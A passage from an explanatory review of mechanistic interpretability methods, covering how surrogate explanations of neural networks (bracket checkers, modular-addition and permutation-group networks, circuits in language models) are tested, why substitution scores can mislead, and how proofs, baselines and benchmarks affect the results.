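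*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), whose lead author also worked on the bracket study, offers a likely reason why four dimensions could be enough for one set of strings and not for another. That study trained a small network to output two features of its input, one easy and one hard. When only the top two directions of variation remained, the network still output the easy feature perfectly, but it needed at least four to do better than chance on the hard one. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a similar network that had learned both features reliably, the easy feature explained over 50 percent of the variance in the layer before the output and the hard one only about 5 percent. A surrogate could therefore keep 95 percent of the variance and lose the hard feature completely.

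Features that are rare in the training data also tend to account for less of the variance. If few training strings are deeply nested, whatever distinguishes depth 9 from depth 10 will contribute little, and a method that keeps only the directions with the most variance will probably discard it. This would add almost no error on the training strings but a lot on deeper ones.

One-position attention failed in the opposite direction, doing slightly better than the original at greater depth. A possible reason is that ordinary attention has to spread out as a text gets longer. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves this for scores that stay within fixed limits. If the highest and lowest possible scores differ by Δ, the largest share of attention that any one of n positions can get is

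1 / (1 + (n − 1)e<sup>−Δ</sup>)

With Δ = 5, the top-scoring position gets 89 percent of the attention when there are 20 positions but only 43 percent when there are 200. More deeply nested strings tend to be longer, so the original network may often face the situation in the table's second row, where forcing all the attention onto one position removes the interference.

Someone who studied only the one-position version would overestimate how well the network handles deep nesting, while someone who studied only the four-dimensional version would underestimate how well it handles new structures. Both would have had good evidence from familiar strings for trusting the version they studied.

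The one-position result also complicates an argument for idealised surrogates. Lindner and colleagues treat an improvement in a network's performance from idealised components as strong evidence for an explanation. That is reasonable if the question is which algorithm the network approximates, and one-position attention may well describe what the second layer is approximating. But the replacement omits the spread of attention that could be causing some of the network's mistakes, and an explanation has to account for those mistakes if it is meant to predict when the network will fail.

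### Code in other languages

Friedman and colleagues repeated the test on code completion. They trained a transformer to complete Java functions one character at a time, reduced its keys and queries, and ran it on programming languages that were not in its training data. The simplified networks again matched the original more closely on Java than on the new languages.

This makes it less likely that the gap is specific to brackets, but the cause is harder to identify. Programming languages differ in many ways, and a network's predictions are usually less confident in a language it wasn't trained on. When two characters are almost equally probable, a small error in the surrogate can change which one ranks first. Agreement would then fall even if the surrogate's errors were no larger. Comparing only predictions that the original network made with similar confidence would help separate these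 causes.

In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) used this control in a related test. Their surrogates are circuits, parts of the network that are kept while the activity in the rest is replaced, for example by averages. On a set of science questions, one circuit from Llama-3.1-8B agreed with the full model on 80 percent of the questions the model got right, but reproduced only 55 percent of its mistakes. On correct answers where the model was about as unsure as it was when it made mistakes, agreement was only 47 percent, so the lower agreement on mistakes came from the model's lower confidence.

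However, for GPT-2 small on the John and Mary sentences, the gap remained after matching for confidence. Four circuits, one found by hand and three automatically, agreed with the model on 97 to 99.5 percent of the prompts it got right but on only 11 to 42 percent of those it got wrong. One circuit's share recovered was 149 percent, meaning that its output favored the right name more strongly than the model's did.

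A surrogate can therefore look better than its network on familiar inputs too, with hardly any effect on an average. On one test set of 26,000 prompts, GPT-2 made only 225 errors. The hand-found circuit reproduced 14 percent of them, so it missed about 193, or 0.7 percent of all the prompts. Restoring attention heads at selected positions raised that share to 75 percent, while agreement on correct answers fell by less than half a percentage point. Some of the components that the original explanation left out evidently caused the model's mistakes.

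### When familiar data cannot separate two rules

In a later study, *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 transformers to accept or reject strings of a single bracket type. Every training string either satisfied both of two rules or broke both. One rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other requires the brackets to nest properly. A network could classify every training string correctly by following either rule, so testing it on similar strings may not reveal which one it learned.

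All 270 were at least 99 percent accurate on familiar strings. On strings such as "())(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but do not nest correctly, some applied the counting rule and others the nesting rule. A small third group accepted any string that began with an opening bracket, though this rule would have failed on half of the familiar strings they were supposed to reject.

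Li and colleagues then replaced every head's attention pattern in each network with even attention to all earlier positions. This was a plausible substitute, since a transformer can in principle check brackets with even attention, and head 0.0 in Redwood Research's bracket checker came close to using it. On familiar strings, the replacement lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.6 percent. On the new strings it had large effects, and the correlation between its effects on the two kinds of string was only 0.24.

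The replacement also made some networks follow the nesting rule less and others follow it more. Li and colleagues scored the new strings by the nesting rule, so the second group's accuracy improved even though these networks, like the first group, had moved away from their original behaviour.

Individual heads could also change their behaviour. On familiar strings, one type of head attended to positions that break the nesting rule if the last position broke it, and otherwise to positions that obey it. The last position obeys the rule in all the new strings, yet a quarter of these heads switched to positions that break it. A program written to match those heads on familiar strings would have predicted the opposite of what they did on the new ones.

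### Larger models and more varied data

None of these later studies repeats Friedman and colleagues' experiment, but a similar problem appears in larger language models. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) found circuits for several variants of the same task that differed in wording, complexity or subject matter. They tested each circuit on the other variants, in GPT-2 small and two models with 7 and 8 billion weights. In 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, each circuit worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one did, and in 7 neither did.

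One task lists which object is in which box and then asks for the contents of one box. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit found on questions about the first object recovered 93 percent of the model's performance on those questions, but 27 percent on questions about the eighth object. To a person these are the same task, and a researcher who had tested only the first kind of question could easily have described the circuit as the way the model remembers what is in a box. However, every circuit for completing a repeated sequence, which is what induction heads do, carried over to the other variants of that task.

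Sparse autoencoders have a similar difficulty. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looked for latents that indicate whether a question can be answered from a given passage. Latents chosen in the usual way, by their performance on one dataset, could easily fail on another even when the autoencoder had others that would have worked there.

Building the surrogate from more varied data can hide the problem instead of fixing it. Rai and colleagues mixed the box questions with addition problems and found a single circuit for both. In Llama-3.1-8B, it recovered 92 percent of the model's performance on addition and 70 percent on boxes. The circuit found on addition alone scored minus 17 percent on boxes, so the two tasks seem to use different mechanisms. Nearly all the connections in the joint circuit were also in at least one of the circuits found on a single task. The joint circuit worked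 on both tasks because it contained two mechanisms, which could not be detected from its scores.

It helps to build the substitute without some kinds of input and then test it on them, as Huang and colleagues did with their extracted bracket programs and longer strings. The held-out inputs have to differ from the others in a way that matters to the explanation. For example, the four-dimensional surrogate handled new combinations of bracket types well but not new structures.

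Some findings from familiar data still hold on unfamiliar inputs. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) started from activations that earlier tests had shown to cause a model's correct answers. In one task, the model had to say whether an item's price lay between two limits, and prompts were altered by, for example, replacing dollars with lira. To check whether the model still computed the quantities named in the explanation on altered prompts, they moved the relevant activations into familiar prompts and ran the model from there. If the model's answer stayed the same, they predicted that it was correct. Across five tasks, this improved the average AUC for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones on unfamiliar inputs by about 14 percent over earlier methods.

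This is good evidence that an explanation found on familiar data can be informative about new inputs, which is a stricter requirement than passing a substitution test. But the method needs the model's activations on each new input, so it can detect that the familiar mechanism has stopped working but can't identify what the model does instead, which a surrogate would have to reproduce.

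## Rival explanations of networks that multiply group elements

A network that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113 has only 12,769 possible inputs. Researchers can test a surrogate on all of them, so unfamiliar inputs can't later expose a mistake, as they did with the bracket networks. But two teams that trained the same kind of network on a similar task, with equally few inputs, reached incompatible explanations, each supported by experiments.

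### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30 percent of the possible additions. By their account, the network turns numbers into angles. At frequency k, the number a becomes the angle w<sub>k</sub>a, where w<sub>k</sub> = 2πk/113, and the embedding stores the sine and cosine of that angle. The attention and feedforward layers then combine the angles for a and b using identities such as

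cos(w<sub>k</sub>(a + b)) = cos(w<sub>k</sub>a) cos(w<sub>k</sub>b) − sin(w<sub>k</sub>a) sin(w<sub>k</sub>b)

Finally, each possible answer c gets the score

Σ<sub>k</sub> α<sub>k</sub> cos(w<sub>k</sub>(a + b − c))

where α<sub>k</sub> is the weight of frequency k. This network uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

For example, 70 + 60 is 130, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 113. When c is 17, a + b − c is 113, which is a whole number of turns at every frequency, so every cosine is 1. The table compares this answer with two wrong ones, weighting all five frequencies equally.

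| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

At frequency 14 alone, 25 would score 0.998, almost as high as the right answer. The other frequencies separate the two.

Nanda and colleagues tested the account by replacing parts of the network with terms from the formula, or by filtering out everything else.

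| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10<sup>−7</sup> |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with fitted formulas in sines and cosines | 2.5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> |
| Keep only the neurons' terms for a + b | 0.55 × 10<sup>−7</sup> |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the final scores | 0.72 × 10<sup>−7</sup> |
| Replace the final scores with the formula | 0.47 × 10<sup>−7</sup> |

Three of the four changes improved the loss, so whatever they removed was not helping. But the improvements are tiny in absolute terms. Random guessing would give a loss of 4.73, and against that baseline every row has a share recovered of almost exactly 100 percent. Any other method that gave the right answers with great confidence would also have a share recovered of almost exactly 100 percent.

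The fit to the scores themselves is better evidence. The network produces about 1.4 million scores over all inputs, and the formula explains 95 percent of their variance with only five fitted weights. The network also depends on the terms in the formula. When Nanda and colleagues removed from the neurons' output the ten directions that carry these terms, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than guessing.

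Lawrence Chan, who co-wrote this account, said in a comment on Redwood Research's post that the account held up well under causal scrubbing, but he gave no figure. He had also checked the later work on groups but stated a result only for modular addition.

The account may not cover every network trained on this task. According to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), Zhong and colleagues found that transformers learn one of two algorithms for it, "Clock" or "Pizza", both of which place the numbers on circles. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) instead proposes a single algorithm at a more abstract level.

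### What a group is

A group is a set with a rule for combining any two members into a member of the same set. One member must leave any member it is combined with unchanged, every member must have an inverse that undoes it, and (ab)c must equal a(bc). The whole numbers from 0 to 112 form a group under addition, with each sum replaced by its remainder after division by 113.

The six rearrangements of three cards form another group. Doing two in a row always gives one of the six, but the order can matter. If the cards are ABC, swapping the first two and then the last two gives BCA, while swapping the last two and then the first two gives CAB.

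Both teams trained networks with one hidden layer of neurons to combine two rearrangements of five cards. The network receives rearrangements x and y and has to identify xy, the result of doing y first and then x. Five cards have 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 ordered pairs.

### Multiplying matrices

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) generalised the account of modular addition. A representation gives each member x of a group a matrix ρ(x), so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the members: ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy). For example, one representation of the rearrangements of five cards gives each rearrangement a 5 × 5 matrix. The entry for i and j is 1 if the rearrangement moves the card in place i to place j, and 0 otherwise.

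By their account, the network's embeddings store ρ(x) and ρ(y), its neurons multiply them, and each possible answer z gets the score

tr(ρ(xy) ρ(z<sup>−1</sup>)) = tr(ρ(xyz<sup>−1</sup>))

Here z<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of z, and the trace, tr, is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. For the 5 × 5 tables, the trace counts the cards that stay in place, so it reaches its maximum of 5 only when xyz<sup>−1</sup> moves no cards, which means z = xy. In modular addition, each ρ is a 2 × 2 rotation matrix and the trace is 2cos(w<sub>k</sub>(a + b − c)), so the earlier formula is a special case.

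The main network in the study used two representations. One is a four-dimensional version of the 5 × 5 tables, and the other is a single number, 1 if a rearrangement takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. The traces for these two explained 84.8 percent of the variance in the network's scores, and using them in place of the scores cut the loss by 70 percent. Replacing the neurons' activations with the entries of ρ(xy) also cut it by 70 percent, from 2.38 × 10<sup>−6</sup> to 7.0 × 10<sup>−7</sup>. Removing the four-dimensional part of ρ(xy) from the neurons raised the loss to 7.55, compared with 4.79 for random guessing.

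The same kind of evidence supported the account of modular addition, and the team found similar patterns in networks trained on seven groups. But in the neurons that handle the four-dimensional representation, ρ(xy) accounted for only 11 percent of the variance, while ρ(x) and ρ(y) accounted for 77 percent. The tests showed that the network needs the 11 percent, but not how its neurons multiply two matrices when they can only add up their inputs and replace negative totals with zero (an operation called ReLU).

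### Sorting by cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the setup and found a different pattern. The rearrangements that leave the card in place 1 where it is form a subgroup, a smaller group inside the full one. Combining every member of a subgroup with the same rearrangement gives a coset, such as the 24 rearrangements that move the card in place 1 to place 5. In over 99 percent of neurons, each input's contribution varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than across the whole group, and in most of these neurons it was almost constant within each coset.

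Suppose a neuron tests whether xy moves the card in place 1 to place 5. Give the five places the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The first rearrangement, y, moves the card in place 1 to some place and contributes minus that place's number. The second, x, fills place 5 from some place and contributes that place's number. If the two places are the same, the contributions cancel and xy moves the card from 1 to 5. A nonzero total means that it doesn't. But ReLU also turns negative totals into zeros, so the network needs several neurons with different numbers to test one coset reliably. An active neuron rules out every answer in its coset, and 25 such tests, one for each pair of places, are enough to identify the answer.

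Stander and colleagues deleted the neurons that did not fit this pattern. Accuracy stayed the same in 126 of 128 networks, and fell to 99 and 98 percent in the other two. They also altered the networks to test the account. For example, if it was right, reversing the sign of both inputs' contributions would do no harm, because they would still cancel, while reversing only one would ruin the network. Both predictions were correct.

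They found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, other than the one-by-one matrices 1 and −1. They think the scores resemble traces because the network in effect counts how many cosets xy and z share.

### Why the experiments could not decide

For the cosets in the example, the two descriptions of the scores are the same. The number of cosets that xy and z share is the number of cards they move to the same place, which is the trace of the 5 × 5 table for xyz<sup>−1</sup>. The accounts therefore can't be distinguished by how well they fit the scores.

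Replacing the neurons can't distinguish the two explanations either. Each entry in the table for xy records whether xy belongs to a particular coset, and the entries of the four-dimensional version are mixtures of these. So when Chughtai and colleagues replaced the neurons' activations with matrix entries, they also inserted the information that the coset explanation requires. Their result is good evidence that the network computes this information, but not that it does so by multiplying matrices.

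Stander and colleagues' alterations have a similar weakness. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated them on networks that add two numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 53. Because 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are the whole group and the one containing only 0, so a network cannot solve the task by sorting numbers into cosets. The table shows average accuracy over 128 runs of each kind.

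| Alteration | Five cards | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the two inputs' embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both contributions | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of either one alone | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise that averages 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise that averages −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every alteration had the same kind of effect on both. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value had seemed especially strong evidence because it reduced the loss, which Stander and colleagues thought the matrix account did not predict. But it also reduced the loss modulo 53. ReLU(t) equals (t + |t|)/2, and Wu and colleagues explain that, in their account, the t/2 terms cancel across neurons. Using |t| therefore roughly doubles the scores and makes a correct network more confident.

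So these experiments could have refuted the coset account, but passing them was weak support for it.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues instead asked whether an explanation could help prove that a network is accurate. The method comes from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which applied it to small transformers that find the largest of several numbers. A program called a verifier receives the network's weights and an explanation, and calculates an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. The guarantee must hold even if the explanation is false, so a bad explanation can only make it weaker.

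The verifier works in four steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
2. Calculate M, the smallest lead that the right answer has over any wrong answer in the idealised network.
3. Calculate L, an upper limit on how much of that lead the real network could lose by differing from the idealised one.
4. Count the inputs for which M is greater than L. The real network must get all of these right.

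Suppose M is 10. If L is 6, the real network is certainly correct on that input. If L is 12, the proof doesn't establish that the network is correct, though it may well be. The idealised network is a surrogate for the whole network, but the verifier puts an upper bound on how far the two can differ instead of only checking whether their answers agree.

The explanation then gets two scores. One is the tightness of the bound, or how close the guaranteed accuracy is to the true accuracy. The other is the length of the proof, which is proportional to the verifier's running time. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats them as tests of an explanation's accuracy and simplicity. Both are necessary because running the network on all 14,400 pairs gives a perfect bound without any explanation, so an explanation must also shorten the proof.

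### How the accounts scored

The coset account gave an accuracy guarantee of 0 percent for every network. Its idealised networks favoured the right answers, but L was always larger than M. One reason is that the account doesn't specify which numbers a neuron should use, so the verifier had to allow for bad choices. The account also leaves out the constant, or bias, that the network adds to each answer's score. Wu and colleagues trained further networks without a bias, and the guarantee was still zero. They could not get a useful guarantee from the matrix account either, because it treats the ReLU step as a black box.

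Their own account keeps what both teams had observed about single neurons and adds how the neurons fit together. For the cosets in the example, there is one neuron, or a group acting as one, for each pair of places i and j, and all 25 use the same five numbers v<sub>1</sub> to v<sub>5</sub>. When a neuron is active, it lowers the score of every answer that moves the card in place i to place j, and slightly raises the others. Adding up all 25 gives each answer z a penalty of

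Σ<sub>m</sub> max(0, v<sub>g(m)</sub> − v<sub>m</sub>), where g = x<sup>−1</sup>zy<sup>−1</sup>

apart from a constant that is the same for all answers. Here g(m) is the place to which g moves the card in place m.

For the right answer, g moves no cards and the penalty is zero. For a wrong answer, g moves at least two cards. The differences v<sub>g(m)</sub> − v<sub>m</sub> add up to zero but are not all zero, so at least one is positive, which makes the penalty positive. For example, if g swaps the first two places and the numbers are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, the penalty is 2.

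Because the penalty depends only on g, the right answer has the same lead for every pair of inputs. The verifier can therefore find M by running the idealised network once. The whole proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every pair.

Wu and colleagues' revised account also explains why Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size. Under this account, a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the first representation and at least 100 for the second.

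Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the five-card group. Their account guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of them, but the average guarantee over all 100 was 50.4 percent, because the guarantee was zero for about half. They inspected the networks and found that 45 did not fit the account. In some of these, the neurons did not all use the same numbers, and in others, some pairs of places were missing. The average guarantee for the 55 that did fit was 91.7 percent.

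All 100 networks matched both earlier descriptions of single neurons, so checking those descriptions could not have shown that nearly half of the networks worked differently from the rest. The failed proofs revealed this difference because a proof has to account for how all the weights work together, including whatever an explanation leaves out.

A failed proof is only weak evidence against an explanation, because a good explanation can yield a poor bound if it is badly translated into a verifier. Wu and colleagues wrote the verifiers for both the coset explanation and their own, and they acknowledge that some of the worst-case assumptions in the coset verifier may have been harsher than necessary.

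The method also becomes harder to use as networks grow. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* identifies the main obstacle as small errors with no pattern that an explanation could use. A proof must assume that these errors combine in the worst possible way, even if they would usually cancel out. The paper suggests estimating typical behaviour instead, which would give up the guarantee.

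## How much behaviour substitutions fail to recover

Wu and colleagues proved what share of inputs a network is certain to get right. That figure has a fixed meaning, which the results of substitution tests rarely have. The table lists the main results, starting with networks trained on a single artificial task and ending with more general models. Percentages in the last column are shares recovered unless otherwise noted. "None" in the baseline column means the result compares the altered network only with the original.

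| Researchers | Network | Part replaced | Surrogate | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | Modular addition, one layer | 433 of 512 neurons | Formulas in sines and cosines | Random guessing | 100% |
| Chughtai and colleagues | Five-card rearrangements, one hidden layer | Hidden neurons | Matrix entries | Random guessing | 100% |
| Palumbo and colleagues | 2-SAT solver, two layers | Whole network | Python program | None | At most 0.29% of verdicts change |
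| Huang and colleagues | Small transformers for 28 tasks | Whole network | Extracted programs | None | 17 tasks with at least 90% of inputs matched |
| Friedman and colleagues | Bracket predictor, two layers | Keys and queries of 1 of 2 heads | Four-dimensional projection | None | Nearly 100% same predictions on familiar structures, fewer on new ones |
| Redwood Research | Bracket checker, three layers | Whole network | Swapped activations | Shuffled labels | 72% |
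| Cammarata and colleagues | InceptionV1 | Curve detectors in one layer | Hand-set weights | None | "(mostly)" recovered, no figure |
| *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* | Language model, two layers | Inputs to 2 of 16 heads | Swapped activations | Same heads run on another text | 35% for the textbook account, 89% after repairs |
| Friedman and colleagues | Code model, four layers | Keys and queries of 1 of 16 heads | 16-dimensional projection | None | On repeated words, 75% same predictions in Java, as low as 61% in other languages |
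| McDougall and colleagues | GPT-2 small | 1 of 144 heads | The head, stripped down | Mean ablation | 76.9% |
| Hayes and colleagues | GPT-2, TinyLlama, Llama-3B | Attention patterns of 25% of heads | Python programs | Zero ablation, as a separate control | Perplexity up 16% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 1 of 12 feedforward layers | Written descriptions | Zero ablation | About 0% |
| Braun and colleagues | Language model, four layers | Attention and feedforward weights | Important pieces only | None | Loss up from 2.71 to 2.94 |
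| Ameisen and colleagues | Language model, 18 layers | All feedforward layers | Cross-layer transcoder | None | Same top token on 50% of prompts |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | Residual stream at one layer | Sparse autoencoder | Zero ablation | 98.2% |

Substitutions based on more specific claims tend to recover less behaviour. This is the best-supported pattern because some experiments varied the claim while keeping the network and baseline the same. The scores for the bracket checker and head 10.7 both fell as researchers added restrictions.

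Losses also tend to grow with the number of parts replaced, as they did when Hayes and colleagues replaced more heads. Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time and expected that simplifying a whole circuit might change the network's behaviour more.

It is less clear whether larger models lose more. The networks that surrogates reproduced almost perfectly were all small, but each also had a single task that a short program or formula can solve. Two studies compared models of different sizes, and their results suggest opposite answers. Gao and colleagues found that larger models in the GPT-4 family need more latents to reach the same reconstruction error. Hayes and colleagues' programs, however, matched attention better in larger models, with average overlaps of 69 percent in GPT-2, 74 percent in TinyLlama and 79 percent in Llama-3B. Hayes and colleagues suggest that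 this is because heads in larger models have narrower functions, but it may also be that more of those heads simply attend to the first token.

There is no typical figure for language models. Only four rows give a share recovered for a language model, and those shares range from about 0 to 98.2 percent. Two of the four use zero ablation as the baseline, but one zeroes a single feedforward layer and the other zeroes the whole residual stream.

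### One surrogate, two percentages

Suppose a network has a loss of 3.0, and a surrogate raises it to 3.1. If d is the loss added by the surrogate and D the loss added by the baseline, then

share recovered = 1 − d/D

Suppose zero ablation of the component gives a loss of 3.2. Then D is 0.2, and the surrogate recovers 1 − 0.1/0.2, or 50 percent. If the baseline is instead a random guess with a loss of 10, D is 7 and the same surrogate recovers 98.6 percent. (A loss of 10 is what a random guess among about 22,000 tokens would give.)

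Percentages measured against different baselines can also rank surrogates in the wrong order. A second surrogate that raised the loss to 3.5 would recover 92.9 percent against the random guess. It would look far better than a surrogate that recovered 50 percent against zero ablation, even though it added five times as much loss.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research wrote that scores like 95 percent would have inclined him to accept an explanation as basically correct. The first surrogate scores above 95 percent whenever the baseline loss is 5 or more. In 2024, Gao and colleagues warned against zeroing the residual stream as a baseline, but *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* still used that baseline in 2026.

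A mild baseline makes the score sensitive to measurement error. If deleting a component adds only 0.01 nats to the loss, an error of 0.005 nats in measuring the surrogate's loss moves the score by 50 percentage points. The three losses (for the original model, with the surrogate, and with the component deleted) are more informative than any share calculated from them.

Some percentages measure only how closely a substitute matches one layer's output, which Shabalin and Piotrowski call reconstruction. They distinguish this from replacement, which measures behaviour by how closely the whole altered model matches the original. Replacement results depend partly on the model's design. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that, with similar numbers of active latents, transcoders changed Gemma 3's predictions more than those of comparable Llama and Qwen models. They link this to an extra normalisation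 step that Gemma 3 applies after each feedforward layer.

### Parts that nobody would miss

If a component has little effect on the network's output, a substitute for it will score well whatever it computes. This seems to have happened with the first quarter of TinyLlama's heads, where Hayes and colleagues' programs did no better than deletion. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, deleting heads raised perplexity more than replacing them with programs at every level tested.

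On the question-answering tests, replacing attention heads with programs gave nearly the same accuracy as deleting them, until about half of GPT-2's heads or a third of TinyLlama's had been removed. GPT-2's accuracy therefore doesn't support the claim that programs capture what 30 to 40 percent of heads do, and TinyLlama's supports it only a little. Llama-3B provides better evidence for it.

Replacing the best-matched heads first also makes the programs look better than they are, because Hayes and colleagues found that a worse match generally meant more damage. The 16 percent rise in perplexity from replacing the first quarter of heads is therefore a poor guide to the effect of replacing the next quarter. Repeating the test on several random quarters would give a fairer estimate of how well programs describe heads in general.

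### Failures that an average hides

Suppose a surrogate works perfectly except at one token in a thousand, where it adds 5 nats of loss. The average loss rises by only 0.005 nats, which most experimenters would consider a success, but if that token closes a bracket in a program, the program no longer runs.

Friedman and colleagues broke down the results for their code model by type of character. Simplifying an attention head usually did little harm to predictions of spaces and Java keywords. But simplifying one head, which seems to be an induction head, cut agreement with the original model to 75 percent on words that had already appeared in the function. An average over all characters and heads would have made this failure look much smaller.

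### Errors that build up

As in the induction experiments, substitutes that score well individually can score poorly when used together. Suppose each of 18 substitute layers, used alone, leaves the model's top token unchanged on 96.2 percent of prompts. If their errors are independent, using all 18 together leaves it unchanged on only about 50 percent of prompts (0.962<sup>18</sup>).

Ameisen and colleagues got the same result for an 18-layer model, but the calculation doesn't explain it, because they trained the latents for all layers together and their test left out the easiest tokens. Real errors are also rarely independent. An earlier substitute's mistakes may give a later one inputs unlike any in its training, which increases the total error, or two errors may cancel, so the only way to measure the combined error is to replace the parts together.

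### Later layers that compensate

Self-repair, in which later layers make up for damage to earlier ones, is not limited to GPT-2 small. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this in a 7-billion-weight model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played professionally. For each prompt, they did the following:

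1. Run the model normally and calculate how much each layer directly adds to the score of the top-ranked token.
2. Replace one layer's output with its output on a different prompt, using 15 alternatives to average out the noise.
3. Calculate every later layer's direct contribution again and compare it with the first run.

After an attention layer was removed, a later attention layer often contributed more, which McGrath and colleagues call the Hydra effect. Late feedforward layers also compensated. They normally lower the score of the top token, and they lowered it less when an earlier layer had stopped raising it.

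For attention layers in the middle of the network, these responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost score, so ablation still did some damage. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the lost contribution accounted for 92 percent of the variation in how much later layers compensated.

Self-repair can't come only from dropout, as earlier researchers had suspected, because this model was trained without it. Dropout is a technique that randomly switches parts of a model off during training. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* found that self-repair also follows the removal of single heads, on all kinds of pretraining text, though it is noisy and imperfect. Possibly 30 percent of it comes from layer normalisation. Removing a component can make the residual stream smaller, and normalisation then scales up what is left.

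Self-repair can hide some of the loss that a bad surrogate causes, but its effect on the share recovered depends on what triggers it. Suppose a component adds 1.0 to the right token's score and a surrogate adds only 0.6, so that its direct contribution is 60 percent of the original's. These figures are invented, with the 70 percent repair rate from McGrath and colleagues:

| What later layers repair | Damage from deletion | Damage from surrogate | Share recovered |
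|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 70% of any shortfall | 0.3 | 0.12 | 60% |
| 70% of the loss from deletion only | 0.3 | 0.4 | −33% |

In the last row, the surrogate does most of what the component did but still scores worse than having no surrogate. McGrath and colleagues found that compensation is roughly proportional to the damage, which supports the case in the second row. But they tested resampled activations, and later layers might respond differently to a surrogate's outputs. Measuring the direct contribution as well as the final loss, as McDougall and colleagues did for head 10.7, would show which case applies.

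### How the method changes a circuit's score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices researchers make when testing a circuit: how finely to divide the network, whether to ablate components or the connections between them, what replacement value to use, which token positions to change, whether to damage a normal run or repair a corrupted one, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. They compared seven earlier studies, and no two made all six choices the same way.

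The researchers who found the circuit that completes the John and Mary sentences in GPT-2 small measured how strongly the model favours the right name over the wrong one, and reported that the circuit recovers 87 percent of that margin. When the circuit was retested with other reasonable methods, the score went above 100 percent or below zero.

Ablating connections gave much higher scores than ablating whole components. Replacing activations with resampled ones gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, at least when Miller and colleagues ablated components. Ablating at every token position also lowered the scores. Ablating connections at specific positions, the combination that best matched the original hypothesis, gave a median score well above 100 percent. An explanation that scores this high has probably left out parts of the model that weaken the behaviour.

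The score even depended on whether averaging came before or after division. Suppose the model's margins on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the average margins gives 2/2.25, or 89 percent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 200 percent, which average 138 percent. The circuit's discoverers had used the first method, and the second gave it a substantially higher score.

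The scores also varied widely between prompts, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. Averaged over all prompts, the circuit matched the model fairly well, but on many individual prompts it did not.

Some of these differences arise because the ablation changes the task, so the scores can differ without either being wrong. Averages taken over similar sentences still contain the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to pick the right name. Zero ablation removes that information, so the circuit must also supply it.

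The same point partly explains why ACDC failed to find known circuits in Tracr networks when it used resampling. In the network that calculates the fraction of "x" tokens, one connection carries only position numbers, which are the same for every input. Resampling that connection therefore changes nothing, while zeroing it breaks the network. Conmy and colleagues' answer key included the connection. When Miller and colleagues used an answer key that matched the ablation, ACDC and two other methods recovered the circuits perfectly.

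### What a shared benchmark fixes

*MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), sets several of these choices in advance. Each prompt has a fixed counterpart that supplies the replacement activations, and the baseline is the network with everything ablated. The score, f, is the fraction of the full network's margin between two answers that the circuit recovers, measured from that baseline, so 1 means that the circuit's margin matches the full network's.

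The benchmark calculates f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 percent of the connections to all of them, so that researchers can't choose a flattering size. It then combines the results in two ways. One is the area under the curve of f, which rewards circuits that perform well. The other is the area between that curve and 1, which penalises a circuit for overshooting the network as much as for falling short. The second is the better model for a substitution test, because a surrogate that outperforms the network also describes it inaccurately.

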